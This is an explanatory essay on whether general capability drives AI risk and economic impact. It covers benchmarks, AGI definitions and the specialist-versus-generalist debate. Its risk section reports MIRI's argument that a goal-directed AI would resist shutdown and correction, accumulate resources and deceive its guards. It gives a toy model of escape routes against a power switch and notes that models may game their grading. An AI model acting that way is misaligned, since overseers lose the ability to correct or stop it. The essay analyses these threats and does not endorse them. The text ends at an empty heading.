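# Whether general intelligence remains central to AI risk and economic impact

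## What general capability means and what is in dispute

General capability is how well an AI system performs across many unrelated tasks, and evaluators often summarize it as a single score. Rankings of AI models use these scores, and much writing about AI's risks and economic impact assumes that they are the scores to track. Researchers now disagree about that assumption because several companies sell models with nearly equal scores and other developers train models for a single field.

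In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professional Go players, by four games to one. One of its moves was so unusual that its engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, as Dean recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), and Lee called the program creative. But AlphaGo could only play Go. It could not translate a sentence, add up a bill or explain the move. Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2026, can do all three and also write software. Anthropic used it to produce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours, as Linford reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

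Which system is better depends on the task. AlphaGo would very likely beat the language model at Go, unless someone let the language model install a Go program and pass on its moves. AlphaGo would be useless for almost any other task.

### The basic terms

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, regardless of how well it does each one. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. General capability includes both the range of tasks and how well the system does them, so a system that does a thousand tasks badly is very general but has little general capability.

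A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that evaluators use to compare models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because everyone faces the same test and can repeat it cheaply. He also warns that people who optimise for one score take shortcuts on whatever it doesn't measure. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models had saturated it, meaning that the best scores were so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguished those models.

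Composite indices reduce this problem by pooling many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), the work of a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its basic form such a curve gives a model's expected score as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand; the statistical fit infers them from the results of models that took overlapping sets of tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI pinned Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those. Epoch AI likens the result to an IQ test, which psychologists use to estimate the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for more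 of the variation in scores across many tests than any other dimension does.

Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its domain. AlphaGo could not get a score, because the index requires results on at least four benchmarks.

A specialised model is one that developers built, or trained further, for one field or task. AlphaGo was specialised from the start. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on data for a particular purpose, so a specialised model may well be based on a general one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and fine-tune it.

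A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and checks its output. The blogger Kenny had spent months trying to get language models to win NetHack, a very hard dungeon game, and in January 2026 was convinced that winning would take a meticulously handcrafted harness. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, which structured the terminal output, sent actions in batches, automated the tedious parts and kept the model's memory in files. The model won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny reports writing none of the code (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). Cases like this make it hard to separate the contribution of the harness from that of general capability, because the model used its general programming skill to write the harness that helped it win.

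### Definitions of general intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalises it as expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades artificial general intelligence (AGI) by breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, and depth, how its performance compares with that of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, and counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's.

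None of these would count AlphaGo as generally intelligent. Chollet argues that skill at one game is little evidence of general intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess superbly must have learned it with a general ability to learn, whereas developers can give a program skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge. Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults but only in a narrow range of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table.

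Whether language models count as general AI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of September 2023 at the lowest level of general AI, "Emerging", because it matched skilled adults at short essays and simple coding but fell short at most other things. Hendrycks and colleagues split cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and gave GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, answers that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. No test result could settle their disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas judges intelligence by breadth and Bach by efficiency.

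Each definition has its critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel fault Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality instead. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun and his co-authors reject the term AGI altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

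Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop "intelligence" as a yardstick and keep only performance across tasks. They write it as

E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is a probability distribution that fixes how much each task counts. They name this quantity generality, though it is closer to what evaluators such as Epoch AI mean by general capability. The awkward part is Q. Nobody has a neutral list of all the tasks in the world, so whoever chooses the tasks and their weights has some influence over which model comes first.

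### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the importance of general capability tend to bundle these claims:

1. General capability separates one system from another, so that overall scores predict which of two systems will do better at a given job.
2. General capability determines how dangerous a system is.
3. General capability determines how large an economic effect a system has.

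Morris and colleagues note that the single concept of AGI maps onto a research goal, predictions of widespread labour substitution, and, for some, the point at which extreme risks appear, so the claims are easily bundled together. Yet any of them could hold without the others. Suppose five companies each sell a model able to break into a hospital's network, and all five models have almost the same overall score. General capability would barely help a buyer choose between them, but it might still be the reason all five are dangerous. Or suppose one model is far ahead of the rest on every index, but the law forbids hospitals to use it. It would then earn nothing from hospitals despite its lead.

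Morris and colleagues allow for that second case by defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system from doing valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Benchmark results therefore bear most directly on the claim about separating systems. Drawing conclusions about danger or economic output from them requires further premises about who uses a system, what they use it for, and what obstacles limit its use.

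"Determines" is also a matter of degree. Nearly everyone thinks that general capability matters and that other things matter too, but they disagree about how much it still explains once one knows how developers trained a system, what software surrounds it and what people allow it to do.

### Driving an outcome and telling systems apart

A cause can be decisive for an outcome and nearly useless for telling cases apart. Some illustrative numbers, which measure no real model, make the point. Let

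usefulness = 2 × general capability + 1 × fit to the task

and suppose that the models on sale average 50 for general capability, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. For fit they average 10, with a standard deviation of 10. The average model then has a usefulness of 2 × 50 + 10 = 110, and general capability supplies 100 of it.

The differences between models look nothing like that. If general capability and fit vary independently, their contributions to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) simply add up:

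(2 × 1)² + (1 × 10)² = 4 + 100 = 104

General capability accounts for 4 of the 104, or about 4%. A buyer who moves from an average model to one that is a standard deviation better in general capability gains 2 points, compared with 10 points for the same step in fit.

Suppose the next generation of models raises general capability by 10 points for every developer. Usefulness rises by 20 across the board, and the ranking does not change. Someone who looked only at the ranking could conclude that general capability had stopped mattering, even though its effect was largest that year.

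The 4% also depends on which models are compared. If adding older, weaker models widens the standard deviation of general capability from 1 to 10, general capability's share of the variance rises to 400 out of 500, or 80%, with the formula unchanged. The "100 out of 110" presupposes a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks, and Epoch AI calls the index's absolute values meaningless by themselves. For real models, the better question is how much usefulness people would lose if general capability fell to, for example, the level of the best models of two years earlier.

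The leading models have similar overall scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led it by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. The three leaders' overall scores are within 4 points of each other, while Astra is 36 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For a buyer choosing among the leaders, the kind of work may matter more than the overall score. But ranking models with such similar scores cannot show how much of what all three can do comes from general capability.

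### From narrow systems to the models of December 2026

For decades AI's most striking results came from narrow systems. As late as 2019, Chollet wrote that the field's major successes were special-purpose programs, which were brittle and took a good deal of human work to repurpose. The superhuman systems that Morris and colleagues listed in their table were all narrow: AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and the chess engine Stockfish.

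Language models became general even though their basic training task, predicting the next word of a text, sounds as narrow as Go. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Even people who think something is still missing accept that AI has become more general. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of human extinction from AI, describes ChatGPT as "generally dumber in some deep sense than a human", yet more general than any AI before it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said AGI might have arrived or be imminent.

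The newest models are stronger again, but which one ranks first depends on the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, behind Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60 points, and Claude Opus 5.5, with 59, come next. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and a cost of $26.54 per index task, the highest in the comparison. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rate it as bad at software engineering. They add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

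Overall scores also depend on how much computation the user pays for. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. The higher score was the best overall at the time, but Opus 5.5 led on only three of the nine component tests, and five other models led on the other six.

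Open-weight models trail closed ones by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best model with released weights scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had yet to release its weights, scored 46. That was 12 points behind Opus 5.5, but Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

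## Arguments that specialised AI must beat general AI, and the replies

Index scores show which model led in a given month, but not whether a general model will stay ahead of a system built for one job. Some researchers think the specialised system must win, citing evolution, economics and a theorem about search algorithms. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made this case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026).

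### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that humans seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution equipped humans to survive in the physical world, so walking comes easily to them and chess does not. The reverse is true for computers, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, plays far worse than programs that are now fairly easy to write. On this view, people call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people.

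The next premise is that a system with a fixed amount of energy must divide it among the tasks it learns, so if the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each shrinks to zero. A rival that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. The authors see the same pressure in nature, where an organism that copes with many environments never has the ideal genes for any one of them, and in markets, where firms that perform too poorly disappear. In neural networks, they point to negative transfer, which occurs when tasks compete for the same parameters and training on one makes the model worse at another. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, whose developers designed and trained it for protein structure alone.

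They conclude that the field should drop AGI as its goal and pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns a new skill. They expect to get there with a variety of models and specialised modules, and argue that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

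The proposal is less opposed to generality than that slogan suggests. Generality includes the tasks a system can learn, so a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would be more general than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues write that their argument does not imply generality is bad, and that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They do reject the goal of a single system that is the best at everything at once.

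### General or universal intelligence

LeCun had already made the argument about humans on a December 2025 podcast, saying there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

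Hassabis meant something weaker than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which spans all computable environments. For him, a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to that. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

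Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle carry out any computation, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

That is true, but Hassabis had largely conceded it. Hospitals, banks and laboratories also need to solve only a small, unusual subset of all possible problems, and we can't infer from the size of the full set how much the problems in that subset have in common. Hassabis's reply is incomplete too, because an architecture that could learn anything with unlimited time and memory might still learn protein folding very inefficiently.

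By November 2026 the debate had shifted to what current models lack. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two days later Musk wrote of entering the singularity. According to the Zoom Tech podcast episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, LeCun responded that AI systems still can't do physical and practical things that a child learns naturally, and that language models won't be enough to reach general intelligence. He proposes world models, which are systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect general AI to beat specialised AI, since a model that understood the physical world would be more general than today's.

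### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical support for specialisation comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider algorithms that search a finite set of points for the best one, such as the cheapest of all possible delivery routes. A problem is a function f that gives every point one of finitely many costs. At each step the algorithm looks at the points it has tried and the costs it found there, then picks a point it hasn't tried. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any sequence of costs d,

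the sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₁) = the sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability that the algorithm meets exactly that sequence of costs. Any measure of performance that depends only on the costs found must therefore have the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems loses to it by the same total amount on the others.

A toy case with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box and finds a coin. Four arrangements remain possible, and each unopened box holds a coin in two of them and is empty in the other two. Opening a box gives no information about the others, so no strategy for choosing the next one can help.

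Now suppose that only two of the eight arrangements ever occur, with coins either in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 2 and 3. A searcher who opens box 2 first always finds a coin there, while one who starts with box 1 or 3 finds a coin there half the time. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state that all algorithms perform equally, averaged uniformly over a finite set of problems, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the costs among the points always produces another problem in the set. The two-arrangement set fails that condition, because shuffling can put the coins in boxes 1 and 3. A collection of ordinary photographs would fail it too, because shuffling a photograph's pixels nearly always produces noise.

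Structure doesn't favour just any algorithm, though. If the coins always lay in boxes 1 and 3, opening the middle box first would be the worst possible start. Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face in practice are not uniformly distributed, but they insist that an algorithm benefits only if its design reflects the particular structure. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes this as alignment between the algorithm and P(f), the probability that each problem comes up:

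P(result) = the sum over all f of P(result | f, algorithm) × P(f)

He adds that the theorems do not advocate a uniform P(f), which serves only as a tool for proving other results.

Whether one learner can suit many real problems is therefore an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that it can, because real data are much simpler than random data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The chance that a program at least k bits shorter than a random string of bits can output that string is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in a million when k is 21. Real datasets can be compressed by far more than 21 bits.

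The group then tested whether neural networks suit simple data even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, which have no spatial structure, into images and fed them to computer vision networks. The group could still prove guarantees for unseen data that accounted for most of the networks' performance. The language model GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, and this tendency was stronger in its larger versions.

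Wolpert had objected that an earlier attempt to refute the theorems with this kind of mathematics merely assumed a particular P(f). He is right that logic alone can't establish a preference for simplicity. But anyone who trains a specialised model also assumes that patterns in past data will continue, so the objection doesn't favour specialised models. A stronger objection is that the vision experiment shows one type of network learning many kinds of data, but doesn't show one trained model doing well on all of them.

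Wolpert and Macready's theorem compares algorithms after the same number of tries on each problem, with no fixed budget of energy to divide among the problems. When Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of finite energy, they are making a second argument, which needs its own support. The theorem also doesn't favour specialists, because a specialist does no better than a generalist or a random guesser when averaged over all possible problems. A specialist wins at its own task because it fits that task, and a generalist can likewise win at many tasks if it fits what they share.

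### The case for general methods and general minds

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power win by a large margin. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go two decades later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models defeated systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped in the short run but eventually held back progress.

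Sutton's essay is about general methods, namely search and learning, rather than general models. Several of his examples are narrow systems that people built with these methods, such as the machine that beat Kasparov, which could only play chess. This is why Goldfeder and colleagues can say they agree with him. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they expect the system itself to still gain from concentrating on proteins.

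DeepMind's 2022 paper *A Generalist Agent* goes further, making a claim about models as well as methods. In a sentence quoted in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, it says that generic models that make better use of computation have also tended to overtake specialised approaches "eventually". This leaves open how long a specialised approach can stay ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from a comparison between species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans can learn to build both, along with a vast number of other things that chimpanzees can't, with brains only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Evolution can't have supplied these skills one by one. As he and Nate Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, distant human ancestors never dealt with skyscrapers or moon rockets,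 so their genes couldn't have encoded how to build them. Yudkowsky infers that tasks which look unrelated must require much of the same mental work. For example, steering a ship and fighting with a spear both require a person to plan in nested steps and correct movements as they happen, though an ancient Greek would have seen them as separate talents.

This is good evidence that a finite brain can have very broad abilities. It is weaker evidence about whether general or specialised systems do better at any single task, and Yudkowsky accepts that programs reached superhuman Go without general intelligence. He and Soares also admit that they can't define general intelligence formally. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may also have other causes. *Evolution of general intelligence* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) finds evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and other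 primates, and supports a theory that animals build their skills largely through social learning as they grow. If that theory is right, humans owe some of their breadth to what they teach one another. Language models get much of that teaching from their training text.

### A worked example of training budgets

Simple arithmetic shows what the argument about finite resources leaves out. The numbers here are invented. A specialist spends 100 units of training on one task. A generalist has B times that budget and spreads it evenly over 100 tasks, including the specialist's, so each task gets B units. Suppose that a tenth of what the generalist learns on each of the other 99 tasks transfers to the specialist's task. Its effective training on that task is then

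B × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10.9B

and it overtakes the specialist once 10.9B exceeds 100, which happens when B is above about 9.2.

With equal budgets, the generalist has 10.9 units of effective training against the specialist's 100 and loses badly, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict. But customers with a hundred different tasks can share the cost of a generalist. At B = 10, the generalist needs a budget of 1,000 units and has 109 units of effective training on every task. A hundred separate specialists would need 10,000 units in total and have 100 units of effective training each. Limited resources are therefore a reason to build the generalist for someone who needs all hundred tasks done.

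For N tasks and a transfer rate t, the generalist wins when

B > N / (1 + (N − 1) × t)

With 100 tasks, the result depends heavily on t:

| Share of learning that transfers from each other task | Budget ratio above which the generalist wins |
|---|---|
| −0.5% (training on other tasks does slight harm) | 198 |
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The formula is also a reply to the point about infinitely many tasks. If t stays at a tenth, the required ratio rises towards 10 as tasks are added but never passes it. Effective training on each task does not shrink towards zero, even though direct training does.

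The assumption that t stays the same is weak, because practice at folding laundry may teach a model nothing about proteins. If only 9 of the other 99 tasks are similar enough for a tenth of their training to transfer, effective training falls to 1.9B and the generalist needs about 53 times the specialist's budget.

### Specialists that start from a general model

So far the specialist has started from nothing, but it could instead fine-tune a finished general model. The generalist with B = 10 already has 109 units of effective training on the task, so adding the specialist's 100 units gives the fine-tuned model 209. It beats the general model it came from, and even a few units of useful extra training would have been enough.

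Without the general model, the specialist would drop from 209 units to 100, although someone who compares the two models will credit specialisation with the whole difference between them. If the next general model has B = 20, it will reach 218 on the task without special effort and overtake the specialist. The specialist's developer can then fine-tune the new model to reach 318, but only if the new model's owner allows it. A developer who must rely on an older open-weight model needs more than 109 units from fine-tuning to get ahead again.

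Goldfeder and colleagues propose something much like this. They want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data first and then adapt quickly to particular tasks. They also observe that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, so a model that appears general can be specialised internally. The dispute over whether specialised AI beats general AI is therefore mostly about how much of the training should be common to all tasks, rather than which kind of system to build.

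Whether specialised AI beats general AI depends on quantities that no theorem provides. One is how much training on one task helps with another, which only training experiments can measure. LeCun's side expects this transfer to be low or negative between distant tasks, while Yudkowsky's argument suggests it is higher than it looks. Another quantity is the ratio of a general model's budget to a specialised model's, which grows if money keeps flowing to a few general models and shrinks if a single industry is rich enough to pay for its own specialised model.

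Access to private data can also favour the specialist. Suppose a hospital group's records make each unit of the specialist's training worth three ordinary units. A specialist trained from scratch then has 300 units of effective training, and the generalist needs a budget ratio of about 27.5 to match it. A specialist that fine-tunes the B = 10 model has 409, compared with 218 for the next general model. That lead would last until the general developer bought the records or found another way to teach its model what they contain.

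## Arguments over which dangers require general AI

A general AI system can be worse than specialized systems at every individual task and still be more dangerous, if the danger comes from combining skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe something close to this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold. Their critics think narrow systems can also cause mass harm, or that a system's permissions matter more than its intelligence.

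### Why generality might lead to catastrophe

The argument often starts with a chess program. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the program Stockfish plays. It keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does, and if the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. It also restricts the opponent's options, because that helps it win. This is harmless because Stockfish can only affect a chessboard.

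MIRI expects a system that can finish long, complicated jobs in the real world to need persistence and broad skill at overcoming obstacles. If such a system ran a factory and its goal differed slightly from what the owners wanted, it would treat a shutdown as an obstacle, like a broken conveyor belt, because both cut production. Changing its goal would also be an obstacle, because the current goal would then go unmet. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. MIRI concludes that such a system would gather resources and resist correction even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

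Breadth matters here because it gives a system alternatives. The online supplement If Anyone Builds It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual drives, but Beth can drive anywhere. If a road closes, only Beth can easily find another way. A system with a single method of obtaining money or computing power is like Alice, because its operators can cut off its supply by blocking that method.

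Suppose a system with the wrong goal has k separate ways to escape control, and defenders block each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.9^k

which is 10% for one route, 88% for 20 and more than 99% for 50.

The weak point is the word "independently". Operators may have one barrier that covers every route, such as a switch that cuts the power. If it holds with probability c, the chance of escape becomes

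(1 − c) × (1 − 0.9^k)

With c at 95%, this never rises above 5%, however many routes the system knows. MIRI would reply that the switch is just another obstacle, and that a more capable system would be better at deceiving the people who guard it, so c would fall as capability rises. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast it would fall, and studying chess programs can't settle that.

The argument also applies only to systems that pursue a goal over time. A model that knew everything but answered one question and stopped would have little reason to resist a shutdown. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) therefore argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A model that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but is passive,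 and a trustworthy personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much damage. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm without proof of fault, and sometimes personally liable under criminal law. Developers of other systems could claim a safe harbour and face ordinary liability.

Autonomy is easier to add to an AI system than generality. A programmer can give a passive language model some autonomy in an afternoon by writing a harness that feeds its output back to it and lets it use tools, but nobody can make AlphaGo general that way. A general model may therefore stay passive only until someone else gets access to it, which makes generality a better warning sign than autonomy. But an operator can remove autonomy just as quickly, which is why many people who worry less about general AI trust oversight.

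A related worry is that models may learn to game their grading, because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people. A narrow program can do this too, for example by exploiting a bug that awards extra points in a video game. Seizing control of the people who do the grading would take much broader abilities.

### Mass harm from narrow systems

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on AGI but argues that other catastrophes could come much sooner. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological skills. Carrying out damaging cyberattacks or helping an amateur build a dirty bomb doesn't require general intelligence either. Models are already superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Transformer expects that, if this continues, the first society-wide dangers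 will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Much of this is a reason to worry before AGI arrives rather than evidence that narrow systems are dangerous. Transformer's example of harmful persuasion is GPT-4o, whose flattery may have played a role in several suicides. GPT-4o fell short of most definitions of AGI, but it could discuss subjects as varied as someone's marriage, medication and favourite novel in one conversation. An amateur bomb-builder would also get more help from a model that can explain many unrelated subjects than from one that covers only a single field. The clearest example of danger from a narrow system is the expert with a biology model.

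Even then, the expert supplies the breadth that the model lacks, because someone has to choose the target, obtain the materials, avoid the police and notice when the plan has gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want to prevent extinction. They can accept that a person with a narrow tool might kill a great many people and still exempt AlphaFold from their proposed halt, because a tool without plans of its own won't try to take over. A government that also wants to prevent an attack that kills a hundred thousand people has to worry about the tool too.

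General systems can also use narrow ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that large language models are mediocre at chess, but a capable one with internet access could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. A model could use a dangerous specialised tool in the same way if anyone can download it. General models therefore become more dangerous as the specialised tools available to them improve, even if the models' own benchmark scores don't change.

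### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, instead use such cases to distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Unlike capability, which belongs to the system, power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people often confuse the two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins his description of "powerful AI" with proving theorems and writing very good novels, which are evidence of capability. He then moves on to ordering materials and directing experiments, but a system can order materials only if somebody lets it.

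Two copies of one model at a bank would score the same on any index of general capability, but they pose different risks if one can only read account records and the other can transfer money without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that no level of capability makes human control impossible. People can choose to keep a very capable system as a tool under supervision, businesses have reasons not to deploy it carelessly, and regulators can give them more. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology describes a long causal chain between rising capability and its effects on society, with risks appearing only when people deploy a system.

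Their critics have two good replies. First, people give AI systems power because the systems are capable. MIRI accepts that developers could bury a superintelligent AI underground with no network connection, but it would then be useless, and companies build AI to affect the world. The bank would not have let a 2020 chatbot transfer money. If a 2026 model makes fewer mistakes than the staff, the bank starts to see supervising it as an expense.

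Second, some capabilities directly give a model power. A model good at finding security flaws may be able to give itself permissions that nobody granted, and a persuasive one may talk an employee into granting them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the idea that control is enough without alignment, meaning without giving a system the right goals.

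Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that neither reply depends on a system being AGI. Evaluators can test for hacking skill directly, without testing unrelated abilities such as novel writing. They also concede that AI might learn to speed up its own improvement without limit, which could make some of its effects arrive suddenly. They want early warning of this, but note that qualifying as AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have this ability.

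Their distinction explains why the same model can be safe in one office and dangerous in another. It is less convincing as a prediction that people will keep limiting what capable systems are allowed to do, because the pressure to remove those limits comes largely from how capable the systems are.

### Bounded services

Both sides of that argument tend to picture a single system with someone supervising it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that superhuman AI could instead consist of many separate services. Sotala (2020) summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superintelligent translator would count, even though it would have to know a great deal about engineering, history and science, because its task would end when the translation was finished.

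On this view, generality lies in the process that creates new services. Research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Someone who needs a new ability would order a new service, as a hospital orders a new scanner, and no existing system would need more ambitious goals. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that comprehensiveness plays the role that generality plays in AGI.

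Limits on time and budget weaken the case for expecting AI systems to seek power. A service with one hour and a fixed budget gains nothing from money that arrives next week. But many valuable jobs have no such limits. MIRI observes that demand for AI that can achieve long-term objectives is high, and a company that wants an AI to run its supply chain for a year can't use one that stops after an hour. It could have another AI coordinate a hundred bounded services, but an AI that directs them all towards one goal for a year looks a lot like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

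Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous general agents, empower bad actors and produce seductive or addictive applications. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) adds a worry that it describes as close to the spirit of Drexler's book. Services may be naturally better at measurable aims, such as raising profits or clicks on a website, than at vague ones, such as giving visitors something of real value. They might then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even if every system followed its instructions.

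People mostly use language models for bounded jobs, such as translating a letter or fixing a program, which supports Drexler's view. But the same model does all of these jobs, so the service itself is general, as well as the process that creates it, and this counts against him. A user who wants an agent with a long-term goal can start from that same model.

### General ability from a network

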